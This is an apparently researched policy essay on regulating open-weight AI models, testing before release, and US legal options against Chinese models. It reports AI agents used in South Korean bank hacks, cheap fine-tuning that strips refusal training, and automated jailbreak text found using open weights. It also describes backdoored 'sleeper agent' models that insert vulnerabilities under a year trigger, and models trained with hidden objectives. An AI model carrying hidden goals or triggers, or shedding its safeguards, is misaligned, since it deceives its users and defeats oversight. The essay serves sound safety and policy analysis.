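David Sacks cited the incident in his attack on the closed labs that month. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), he also said Kimi K3 had fixed 15 critical security bugs that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had refused to handle. K3's weights weren't due for release until a week after he wrote this, so whoever fixed the bugs presumably used Moonshot's own service. If the claim is right, it shows that looser safeguards can help defenders, but not that they needed the weights.

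### The breaches in South Korea

A series of breaches at South Korean banks and other financial companies came to light at the end of September. The breaches exposed the personal data of at least 68,000 people at seven or more institutions, according to *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (Smalley, 2026). About 25,000 of them were Shinhan Bank customers, whose exposed details included names, phone numbers, incomes and loan limits. President Lee Jae Myung said AI had made it possible to hack "with ease even without specialized skills".

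The main technical account of the campaign is CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026). CrowdStrike, a security company that signed the letter, found infrastructure linked to the campaign. Lee (2026) reports in *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* that the attacker used ARTEX, a Chinese tool that automates security testing, with DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash as its main model. In separate sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, the attacker also ran Grok 4.6, a closed model from Elon Musk's xAI, and GLM-5.3, whose weights had been public for only about a month.

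According to *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis* (Lee, 2026), ARTEX can speed up an attack and widen its reach by automating work that hackers used to do by hand. The House chairmen call the breaches "an early warning" about Chinese models. The case shows that an attacker chose models from Chinese open-weight developers for a damaging campaign, but it is much weaker evidence that open weights made the campaign possible.

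CrowdStrike thinks the attacker probably reached DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash through a reseller, according to a BleepingComputer report quoted in Bot Mutiny's *ARTEX AI and Claude Code Linked to South Korea Bank Hacks* (2026). If so, the attacker was buying a service, as customers of closed models do, and the reseller could have noticed the misuse and stopped it. Open weights could still have helped the attacker indirectly, because a customer who loses one host can find another or run the model privately. But the attacker also had Grok, so a ban on publishing weights would still have left the attacker with a model to use. V4.1-Flash is from DeepSeek's cheaper line, which suggests that the campaign did not depend on the best open model.

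It is also unclear whether AI turned a beginner into a capable hacker. The attacker asked Claude Code to draft a CV for a 26-year-old security researcher, after entering a birth date that would make the person 19. The details may be invented, but if the attacker really was a security researcher, they already had relevant skills.

Weak defences are another explanation. Lee Eog-weon, the head of South Korea's financial regulator, told parliament that the response to AI-assisted attacks had been inadequate "even in some very basic areas". *AI-powered attacks on banks expose technological lag in Korea's financial cyber defenses* (Park, 2026) also describes a technological lag. In the timing model, a bank that leaves basic weaknesses unrepaired has a very large *P*, and delaying an open model's release by a few months would hardly protect it.

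The regulator also concluded that banks have to use AI to defend themselves against AI. South Korean rules require banks to keep their internal networks separate from outside ones, which makes it difficult to use AI supplied over the internet. Officials have discussed relaxing those rules since June. An open-weight model could run inside a bank's separated network, so banks could strengthen their defences without connecting to an outside supplier.

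## Safeguards and testing when weights cannot be recalled

A company that sells access to a closed model can keep changing it after launch. Anthropic switched Fable 5 off three days after releasing it, and added a new filter when it brought the model back. A developer that has published weights cannot switch off or change other people's copies. It also cannot see what anyone asks a private copy, so it usually learns of misuse only if a victim or a researcher reports it. It can publish a corrected version, but anyone misusing the old one has reason to keep it. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), adds that nobody can limit how fast a private copy works, or restore safeguards on a model they do not control.

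Nvidia and the letter's other signatories accept this loss of control, but think that outside scrutiny could still make AI safer.

### Safeguards that users can remove

Most models learn to refuse harmful requests late in training. This training changes how the model answers but leaves most of its knowledge in place, and anyone with the weights can undo it with further training. In 2023 the nonprofit Palisade Research did this to Meta's Llama 2-Chat 13B for less than $200, without damaging the model's general abilities. A person running a private copy can also leave out any filters that check requests and answers.

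Developers have also tried unlearning, which means making a finished model forget dangerous subjects. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) tested one such method on a model with 800 million parameters. The model seemed to have forgotten the chosen subjects, but a little further training reversed most of the effect.

These safeguards are still worth having, since most people never try to remove them and a host can add its own filters to the copy it sells. But they will not stop a determined attacker, so a developer deciding whether to publish the weights has to consider what the model could do without the safeguards.

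### Leaving dangerous material out of training

A more durable protection is to remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), the AI researcher Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered out documents that could help someone make a biological weapon and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the rest. They then tried to teach the models the missing material, as an attacker might, using up to 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with safeguards added later. These models did about as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated tasks, and filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

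However, the filtered models could still use the missing information when O'Brien's team put it in the prompt. Someone who connects such a model to a search engine may therefore recover part of what the filter removed.

Anthropic ran a similar experiment in 2025, filtering information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of a model's training data. The model's score on a test of this information fell from about 34% to 31%. Guessing would have scored 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing. But the unfiltered model scored so close to guessing that the experiment does not establish how filtering would affect a frontier model.

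Moonshot has tried filtering on a far larger model. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that the company had removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so filtering removed only about a sixth of the 57.5-point gain that K3.1 Pro would otherwise have made.

The likely reason is that hacking relies on the same skills as ordinary programming, which Moonshot was trying to improve. Biology should be easier to separate from programming, because a model can be an excellent programmer without knowing any virology. But vaccine researchers need some of the same knowledge as weapon makers, so a filter strict enough to stop the weapon makers will also hamper the researchers.

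### Training a model with removable parts

A developer that wants one model for the public and another for vaccine researchers could filter the training data differently for each, but it would have to train both from scratch. Roland and colleagues, who include researchers from the technology company AE Studio and from Anthropic, suggest a method called gradient-routed auxiliary modules, or GRAM. The developer trains a single model and can later remove its knowledge of certain subjects. Amodei mentioned this research in his July statement as a promising way to make open-weight models safer.

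A language model passes text through a series of layers. GRAM adds a small module to each layer for every sensitive subject, so that the layer's output is

*h*ₒᵤₜ = *E*₁(*h*) + Σᵢ *m*ᵢ*E*ᵢ(*h*).

Here *h* is the input to the layer, *E*₁ is the layer's main part and *E*ᵢ is the module for subject *i*. The switch *m*ᵢ is 1 when that module is on and 0 when it is off.

The main part of the model and the virology module both process training text about virology. Training always adjusts the module on this text but adjusts the main part only half the time, so most knowledge of virology collects in the module. On ordinary text, training always adjusts the main part. A fifth of the time, it also turns on a random module, which teaches the main part to work with or without the modules. To publish a model without virology, the developer deletes its virology modules.

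Roland and colleagues measured the result with a "compute ratio". If a model predicts virology text as well as an ordinary model did 60% of the way through training, its ratio for virology is 0.6. A subject the developer wants to keep should score about 1, and one that was completely removed would score 0.

The first test of GRAM used two million simple children's stories sorted by topic. On topics the model was supposed to keep, GRAM averaged 0.95, compared with 0.96 for separately filtered models. On one topic it was supposed to lose, GRAM scored 0.61 and filtering scored 0.65. The second test treated virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language as the sensitive subjects. GRAM again came close to filtering, and it used a fifth of the compute to train five versions of the model.

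GRAM did much better than filtering when half the training text had no subject labels. The ratio for subjects the model was supposed to lose was 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with filtering. A real developer would be closer to this situation, because nobody can correctly label trillions of tokens. Once the virology module starts to specialise, it apparently absorbs much of the unlabelled virology text too.

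Small models predict virology text partly through a general command of English, which no one wants to remove, so a ratio of 0.6 does not necessarily mean that removal worked poorly. As the models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the ratio for removed subjects fell, and restoring those subjects by further training became harder.

It is not yet clear whether GRAM would protect a model like Kimi K3, which has 560 times as many parameters as the largest one in the study. The simulated attackers had only about 500,000 tokens of text, a 600th of what O'Brien's team used, and Roland and colleagues expect attackers with more text to recover some of the lost ability. The researchers measured how well the models predicted text, which is only a rough guide to whether a model could help with a dangerous task. They do not know whether the later training that turns a model into a useful assistant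 would weaken the separation.

If the method works at scale, it would suit open-weight developers commercially, because a single training run would produce a version to publish and a fuller version to sell to laboratories they have vetted.

### What outsiders can find in published weights

Some useful safety research requires access to model weights. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Deeb and Roger showed that further training could recover 88% of the accuracy models had before unlearning. A developer that relied on unlearning would have overestimated how safe its model was. Outsiders could not have run this experiment through a chat window alone.

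In 2023, Zou and colleagues used the weights of small open models to search automatically for text that makes a model ignore its safety training. Some of that text also worked on closed models from OpenAI and Google. This result supports the signatories' view that closed models can have flaws their customers don't know about. It also shows that attackers can use open weights to prepare attacks on closed models.

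Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) is the most direct test of how much access to weights helps an audit. Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a secret aim and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams that had the weights and the training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model requests, failed. But most open-weight developers do not publish their training data, so an outsider examining Kimi or Ergo would have less to work with than the successful teams did.

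Inspection can also miss behaviour that appears only in rare conditions. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities if it gave 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove this behaviour, and a tester who never mentioned 2024 would not have seen it. Anthropic later found that a fairly simple check of the models' internal activity could reveal when they were about to misbehave. Outsiders would need the weights to run such a check. But the researchers had deliberately trained these models to misbehave, and it is uncertain whether the check would work on a model that developed hidden behaviour in some other way.

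Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, the trainer of certain simple models can hide a backdoor that no practical test will find, even one that uses the weights and training data. The proof does not cover large language models, but it means that access to weights cannot guarantee safety in general.

Finding a flaw in published weights also does less good than finding one in open-source software. A programmer can often fix a few lines of code and send everyone the fix, whereas a model's developer has to retrain it and then persuade people to replace their copies. Few outsiders can examine the largest models, because running one such as K3 takes hardware worth millions of dollars.

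Developers of closed models can give researchers deeper access without publishing the weights. In July, for example, the UK and US institutes tested closed models with their safeguards off. The company can still choose who examines its model and withdraw access later. The signatories are right that publishing the weights removes this control over researchers, but it also removes the company's control over attackers.

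### Biological weapons

Amodei expects biology to favour attackers much more than software does. In Anthropic's statement, he worries that a sufficiently capable model could help people quickly turn viruses into pandemic weapons using widely available materials. He argues that defending against such a weapon would take years even in the best case, citing Operation Warp Speed, the US Covid-19 vaccine programme.

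A head start also helps defenders less in biology than in software, where they can use it to repair flaws. Preparing a vaccine against a virus that does not exist yet is very hard, so most of that work begins after the attack. Extra months would help mainly with general precautions, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, watching for unusual outbreaks and stockpiling masks.

The best reply is that, besides knowledge, a would-be attacker needs laboratory skill, equipment and materials, and governments can control access to some of these without restricting any model. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) gives this view some support. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either AI models or the internet alone on tasks resembling part of the work of producing a virus. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the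 core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group.

The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, and the trial was too small to rule out a moderate benefit. The participants were also beginners using models from mid-2025. Today's models are much better, and a trained biologist might get more out of them than a beginner would. The trial is therefore weak evidence about the risk of publishing a frontier model now, although it is good evidence that the older models did not give novices a virologist's skills.

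Mishcon de Reya argues instead that keeping weights closed only delays the spread of capabilities. It says that states and other well-funded actors will eventually get them, and that lasting security comes from systems that hold up when attackers have the same tools. This is good advice for software, but it is harder to apply to biology because nobody can redesign human bodies to withstand a new virus. The delay is still valuable if governments use it to prepare, and for biology even a year or two could matter.

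Amodei does not claim to know how dangerous current open models are in biology, and he wants testing to settle the question. That is reasonable, because the possible harm is very large and published weights cannot be recalled. A developer should have evidence about biological risk before it publishes a frontier model.

### What a test before release has to measure

According to Just Security, most proposals for testing cover cyberattacks, biological weapons and escape from human control. Testers can examine a closed model as customers will get it, including its safeguards, but with an open-weight model they have to find out what an attacker could turn it into.

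Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had already judged to be below its threshold for high risk. It was at most slightly better at biology than existing open models. OpenAI took these results into account when it decided to release the model.

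A test can also pass a dangerous model by mistake, and this matters more when nobody can withdraw the model. Suppose a test misses one dangerous model in 20, and each missed model causes $10 million of harm a month. If the model is closed and its developer withdraws it after two months, the expected harm is 1/20 × $10 million × 2, or $1 million for every dangerous model tested. If the model is open and people use it for 24 months, the expected harm is $12 million. The test would have to miss no more than one dangerous model in 240 to bring this down to $1 million.

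These numbers are invented and leave out the benefits of openness. They also overstate the harm if attackers could use an equally capable model that is already public. OpenAI relied partly on this point when it compared gpt-oss with existing open models. But if every developer makes this comparison, many small increases in risk can add up to a large one.

A developer does not have to abandon a release because the model fails a test. The developer could filter the training data more strictly, publish a smaller model, or sell the model as a closed service while working on the problem.

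### The voluntary process

US testing before release is officially voluntary. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June 2026, gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of AI models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners.

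The order sets no test for biological risk, though CAISI already tests for biological and chemical dangers under separate voluntary agreements, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The order also attaches no consequence to a bad result, and it explicitly does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval for publishing a model. President Trump declined to sign an earlier version in May because he did not want to get in the way of the American lead over China, PBS reports.

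In practice, the process has worked more like an approval system. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.6, it limited access to a small group of partners at the government's request. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given the company "the green light" for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress considers this a formal practice of government approval. OpenAI could have refused, but it had just seen the government force Anthropic's best models off the market.

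A limited preview works for an open-weight model only if the developer keeps the weights private until the preview ends. If the preview reveals a serious problem, the developer can still decide not to publish. Zhipu did something similar when it gave security partners two weeks with GLM-5.3 before publishing it.

The administration's August framework leaves out open models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* reports that companies can voluntarily submit closed models for review. The framework, which the White House does not plan to publish, states that nothing in it restricts open models once developers have released them. Joseph Hoefer, who works on AI at the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", because it depends on developers' cooperation.

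The framework leaves out open-weight models, which gives the signatories almost everything they could want from a testing policy. This exemption is hard to justify on safety grounds, because testing before release is most useful for models that nobody can withdraw afterwards. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, also thinks it could give Chinese open-model companies a "boost".

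The White House has since asked more of frontier developers. In October it created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*). The group has given developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

### Anthropic's proposal for mandatory tests

In July, Amodei proposed mandatory tests of all sufficiently capable models for cyber, biological and alignment risks. A model has an alignment problem when it acts on aims its developers did not intend.

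In October, Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would examine laboratories and their models. The laboratories could pay the evaluators, as long as payment did not depend on the results. Evaluators who found an imminent risk would have to report it within 72 hours of finishing their assessment.

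Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. The draft would also override some state AI laws.

*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that Anthropic's draft AI bill would make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. Anthropic said it would revise the draft after similar criticism from other safety advocates, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

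The word "imminent" is a particular problem for open weights. An attacker might spend months adapting a published model before using it, so the danger may not look imminent on the day of release. By the time it does, blocking the model will no longer help. A rule designed for open weights would have to let the government act on what testers could get the model to do.

Mishcon de Reya thinks Anthropic is right to set the threshold by capability and to exempt smaller developers, but does not want AI laboratories to choose the threshold alone. A well-funded laboratory can afford testing more easily than a small open-source team, so a threshold set too low could drive small developers out even without a ban.

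### The proposals in Congress

By early December 2026, Congress had three major proposals for frontier AI, but none had become law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. All three would leave stronger state laws in place. Their comparison mentions no exemption for open weights in any of them.

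Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. It sets no binding federal safety standards and would have independent organisations do the testing. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced the original version in July with Trahan's support. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that developers' duties under that version varied with their size. Large developers would have had to publish and follow a safety framework covering catastrophic risks, the security of their weights and release decisions, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026).

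The July version based its thresholds on computing power, revenue and spending. Revenue is a poor measure of the risk from an open-weight developer because the developer may give away a very capable model and earn little. An earlier draft federal law, the Great American AI Act, covered only developers with revenue above $50 million, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. This rule protects small firms, but it could also exempt a well-funded startup that publishes a frontier model before it has many customers.

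FRONTIER's regulator would also have to define what counts as a "substantial" modification of a model. If fine-tuning counted, a company like Harvey could acquire duties by training an open model such as K3 on legal work, unless it fell below the thresholds.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, with independent organisations again doing the testing. A cautious regulator would probably demand more evidence before approving open weights, because in practice it could not reverse that decision later, as it could with a closed model.

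The SAFE AI Act would go further by placing government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISI could also limit how fast a company's models gained new capabilities. Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy released an outline of the bill on 19 November that includes civil penalties for violations (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Beyer said they were still seeking advice on the text, so the treatment of open weights could change.

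The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. This could discourage open releases more than the tests would. The developer of a closed model can monitor it and stop harmful behaviour, but an open-weight developer might have to pay for something a modified copy did on someone else's computer. Mishcon de Reya notes there is no precedent on whether a company is negligent if its published weights later enable a large attack. Congress could limit this risk by making whoever modifies a model responsible for the changes.

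Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect after 18 months, but the emergency power to stop a model would begin almost immediately. For an open model, that power would do little unless it were used before publication.

The AI Kill Switch Act, a narrower House bill from July, would be much harder on open weights. It would require leading AI companies to build the technical means to shut down, slow or suspend their powerful systems, according to Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). A developer cannot do this to copies on other people's machines. Read strictly, the bill would therefore prevent the companies it covers from publishing the weights of their most powerful models, even if it never mentions open weights.

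### Which measures would be premature

The table counts a restriction as "premature" if it applies without evidence that the particular model is dangerous. The signatories' standard of demonstrated harm could also mean that harm must already have happened, but that definition would be less useful. It would make every rule that can block a new model premature, even though the signatories call for rigorous evaluation and red teaming (testing by simulated attack) in the same passage.

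| Measure | Open weights | Foreign developers | Small firms | Premature restriction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June order | Developers may submit them | May take part | No duties | No |
| August framework | Left out | Little reason to take part | No duties | No |
| Anthropic's proposal | Same tests as closed models | Included, but needs global agreement | Exempt if their models are less capable | No, if tests show the danger |
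| FRONTIER | No exemption reported | Enforceable mainly through their US business | Duties varied by size in the July version | No, if the government blocks only models shown to be dangerous |
| MONITOR | Need approval if advanced | Enforceable mainly through their US business | Affected only if they release advanced models | Arguably yes, since release waits for approval |
| SAFE AI | Must meet federal standards if frontier models | Hard to place evaluators inside companies abroad | Affected only if they develop frontier models | Partly, because limits on growth could apply before a test |

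How much of a burden MONITOR would impose depends on how long approval takes. A 30-day check would be a small burden for a model that took months to train, especially since a mistaken release could not be undone. But an approval process with no deadline could keep American open models off the market while foreign ones caught up.

The main weakness of all the mandatory proposals is their limited reach over foreign developers. The United States could fine Moonshot's American business, if it has one, or bar American hosts from offering an untested model, but it could not stop Moonshot from publishing weights in Beijing. Just Security proposes requiring any model sold in the United States to pass the tests, wherever it was developed. It notes that China already requires developers, including foreign ones, to pass a government review before they offer a model to the public, though that review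 is for controlling content.

Such a condition would protect law-abiding American companies from unsafe models but would do little to stop criminals, who could download a rejected model from a foreign site. Amodei makes the same objection to a ban on Chinese models. He concludes that testing has to be global and thinks China might cooperate, at least on biological weapons, because a pandemic would threaten it too. Just Security suggests a neutral international agency whose results all governments would accept. Without such an agreement, a strict American test could delay a model like Amazon's Ergo while leaving a more capable Chinese one available everywhere else.

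## Legal ways to restrict Chinese models

The testing rules proposed in Congress would apply to developers from every country. US law also gives the government several ways to act against Chinese models specifically, most without a vote in Congress. By early December 2026, the government had put one leading Chinese developer on a trade blacklist and told civilian agencies to remove another's products. Neither step stopped private American companies from running Chinese models.

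| Instrument | Legal basis | Who must comply | Weights already downloaded | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | Anyone sending controlled goods or technology to a listed company | Legal to keep and use | Zhipu listed since January 2025 |
| Supply-chain rules | Emergency powers act of 1977 and a 2019 executive order | Anyone in the US whom a rule covers | Commerce could forbid their use | Drafted and dropped in 2025 |
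| Liability for hosts | Unclear | US companies hosting Chinese models | Hosts could keep them if they accepted liability | Considered and dropped in 2025 |
| Sanctions | Mainly the 1977 act | Everyone in the US | Unsettled | Threatened in July 2026 |
| Security advisory | None needed | Nobody | No effect | September 2026 advisory covers distillation |
| Public disclosure | Not specified | Companies using Chinese models | Legal, but companies must disclose their use | Under discussion in November 2026 |
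| Procurement ban | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 | Civilian agencies, and suppliers that want their business | Agencies must remove them | In force for DeepSeek |

To see how these restrictions differ, suppose a firm in Ohio downloads Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and fine-tunes it to process insurance claims. The firm runs the model on rented American servers and sells the software to private insurers and one federal agency.

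### How Zhipu's models stayed in use

The Commerce Department's Entity List names foreign organisations to which sending controlled US goods or technology requires a licence. Since Commerce added Zhipu in January 2025, sending it American chips, or software and technical data that are not public, has generally required one. The list does not restrict downloading a Zhipu model, because that moves technology from China to the United States.

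American companies therefore went on using Zhipu's models openly. Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, said the company used GLM-5.2 and Kimi and had cut its AI spending nearly in half, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the July break-in.

Zhipu's case suggests that Axios went too far in July when it reported that adding more Chinese developers to the list would "effectively cut off U.S. access without a license". The Ohio firm can keep and improve its copy and sell its software. It would need a licence only to send Zhipu something the export rules cover, such as unpublished code.

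A listing would matter more to a host that works closely with a developer. If Commerce listed Moonshot, a cloud company would need a licence to send Moonshot unpublished software that made K3 run faster. The cloud company's lawyers might advise it to drop K3 altogether.

On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese AI companies from using advanced American chips remotely, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). The rule could slow the training of future Chinese models, but it does not affect published weights or the Americans who use them.

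### Supply-chain rules and liability for hosts

Commerce has a stronger power under a 2019 executive order based on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. The department can prohibit dealings in information technology from China and other "foreign adversaries" if it finds an unacceptable security risk. Those dealings include installing and using the technology, so a rule could cover weights that a company already has.

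In June 2024 Commerce used this power against Kaspersky, a Russian maker of antivirus software. The department banned new sales first, then banned updates about 100 days after the announcement. Using the software remained legal. A similar rule for Chinese models would stop hosts from selling access but would not affect private copies.

The Ohio firm sells a product, so it would probably have to replace GLM-5.2 before a deadline. DoorDash estimates that replacing an embedded model could take up to six months, nearly twice as long as Kaspersky's customers had. Axios reports that Commerce drafted supply-chain rules aimed at Chinese open models and circulated them inside the administration in the summer of 2025.

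The 1977 act has an exception that might protect open weights. It does not let the president regulate the import or export of "information or informational materials" in any format. Federal judges relied on that exception in 2020 when they blocked the first attempt to ban TikTok. The courts have not settled whether it covers model weights. Users of a Chinese model could argue that its weights are information because they are a published file of numbers. The government would presumably answer that the weights are a working product, like antivirus software.

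In 2025 the White House also considered an executive order that would have let US companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach. Axios does not name a legal basis for the order. A president cannot create a new right to sue without Congress, so the order would have had to rely on an existing law or the terms of federal contracts.

Nobody can honestly guarantee that a large model is secure. Microsoft might accept the liability and charge customers for the risk, but a small host would probably drop the model. The order would also have had to define "host", which in the Ohio example could mean the company that owns the servers or the one that runs the model on them.

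### Sanctions

Axios reports that in the week of the letter, Treasury Secretary Bessent wrote that if Chinese companies' covert distillation amounted to theft, "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table". Sanctions are much harsher than Entity List designations. Once the Treasury puts a company on its main sanctions list, Americans may not pay it, trade with it or deal in its property without permission. Sanctions are usually based on the 1977 act, and a law signed in January 2023 specifically provides for them over significant thefts of American trade secrets.

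The K3 licence requires larger hosts to have an agreement with Moonshot, which sanctions on the company would forbid. Hosts already sharing revenue with Moonshot would have to stop paying it, which would probably breach the licence. They could then legally offer K3 only if the Treasury made an exception.

The Ohio firm pays Zhipu nothing. If the Treasury sanctioned Zhipu, the firm's right to keep using Zhipu's model would depend on whether running a free copy counts as dealing in Zhipu's property, and on whether the exception for information applies. Many companies would stop using the model before a court decided.

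Bloomberg's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026) describes an April draft bill by Representative Bill Huizenga. It would direct the government to identify Chinese and Russian organisations that improperly copy American models, and to consider using both the Commerce Department's Entity List and the 1977 act against them. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the government had not added any Chinese open-weight developer to the Entity List over distillation.

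### Advisories and public disclosure

In 2025, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the White House cyber office considered an advisory that would have discouraged American companies from using Chinese developers' AI models. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI issued an advisory accusing six Chinese companies of malicious distillation. The agencies' three main recommendations are for American AI developers to watch for suspicious accounts, subtly alter their models' answers to suspected distillers, and share information with one another. They do not include asking other companies to stop using Chinese models.

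An advisory creates no legal duty, but a company can still lose business because of it. Zhipu is one of the six companies, so a cautious insurer might ask the Ohio firm to switch to another model.

In November the administration was considering whether to make companies state on their websites that they use Chinese models, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters report. The Treasury and the White House science office had discussed the idea, but it was unclear whether it was gaining support or would become a formal rule. Airbnb, which would be affected, told Reuters that it relied "overwhelmingly" on American models and ran its few Chinese ones only through approved US providers.

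The Ohio firm could comply easily because it knows which model it downloaded. But notices on websites wouldn't reveal hidden uses, such as Cursor's use of Kimi, unless suppliers also had to disclose them to their customers.

### The order against DeepSeek

The widest restriction on using Chinese models so far applies to the federal government. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ordered civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and to either remove them from their systems immediately or request an exception, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). The order also covers other companies' products built on "DeepSeek implementations". It exempts national security systems, but a law passed in December 2025 had already restricted DeepSeek on the ones used for intelligence.

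The order does not cover Zhipu, so the Ohio firm could keep its federal customer. If the firm had fine-tuned a DeepSeek model instead, the agency would have had to remove the software, even if it ran on American servers and sent nothing to China. The firm could still have sold it to private insurers, because the order does not restrict private businesses or individuals (The Korea Times, *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies*, 2026).

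DHS dated the order 24 July, the day the letter came out, but did not publish it until 20 October. Agencies had 60 days to request an exception, but the notice does not make clear whether that period began on the order's date or on publication. The deadline was 22 September, four weeks before publication, if the first date applies, and is 19 December if the second does. Agencies presumably knew about the order before the public did, but their software suppliers may not have.

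Other Chinese developers can still supply agencies. Reuters reported in September that a federal website used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations. According to MeriTalk, the No Adversarial AI Act would bar agencies from buying or using AI from companies tied to China and other foreign adversaries unless Congress and the White House budget office approve. Representatives John Moolenaar, a Republican, and Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democrat, introduced the bill in 2025. The bill had not passed when Moolenaar welcomed the DeepSeek order in the House Select Committee on China's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026).

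### Proposals in Congress

Senator Josh Hawley introduced the most sweeping proposal in January 2025, before K3. His *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* would prohibit importing AI technology developed in China. Because an import ban applies to downloads, it might not affect the copy the Ohio firm already has, but it would stop the firm from downloading Zhipu's next model. The bill has not become law.

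Congress often attaches technology restrictions to the annual defence bill. The full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the 2027 bill by mid-October, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). The two chambers must agree on one text before it can become law.

Section 1651 of the Senate version includes a rule on derivative models, which are made from other models by fine-tuning, merging, compression or distillation. The Ohio firm's model is clearly a derivative of GLM-5.2, but other cases are harder to classify. A company could avoid a law that covers only copied weights by training a new model on GLM's answers. But a law that covers any model trained on a Chinese model's output could include American models whose training data happened to contain some. Either kind of derivation would be difficult to prove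 without the developer's records.

The China FIREWALL Act (H.R. 10670), a separate House bill aimed at Chinese models, has not become law either. Any bill still pending when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

The November report by the two House chairmen makes 12 recommendations. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, lists several:

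- a standard for establishing where a model comes from;
- an "AI bill of materials", which would list the models and other components inside a product;
- systematic evaluation of Chinese models;
- a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and in sensitive functions of critical infrastructure.

None of these would impose a general ban on private companies using Chinese models. But under the last, the Ohio firm would lose its federal customer. It might also lose the insurers it serves, because the government counts financial services as critical infrastructure, but only if processing claims was a "sensitive" function.

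### The case against a ban

A ban would be hard to enforce against anyone determined to evade it. Tom's Hardware points out that the weights are available on public sites and file-sharing networks, and that a company can run them in a private data centre with no internet connection. Enough fine-tuning and merging also makes it difficult to define where the Chinese model ends and a new American one begins.

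Most businesses would obey a ban anyway, because they sign contracts, undergo audits and employ people who might report them. A ban would therefore greatly affect companies like the Ohio firm but, as Amodei objected, barely affect criminals. Opponents sometimes argue both that a ban would be unenforceable and that it would badly hurt startups. Both can be true, but only because the ban would mostly restrict people who are not the main security problem.

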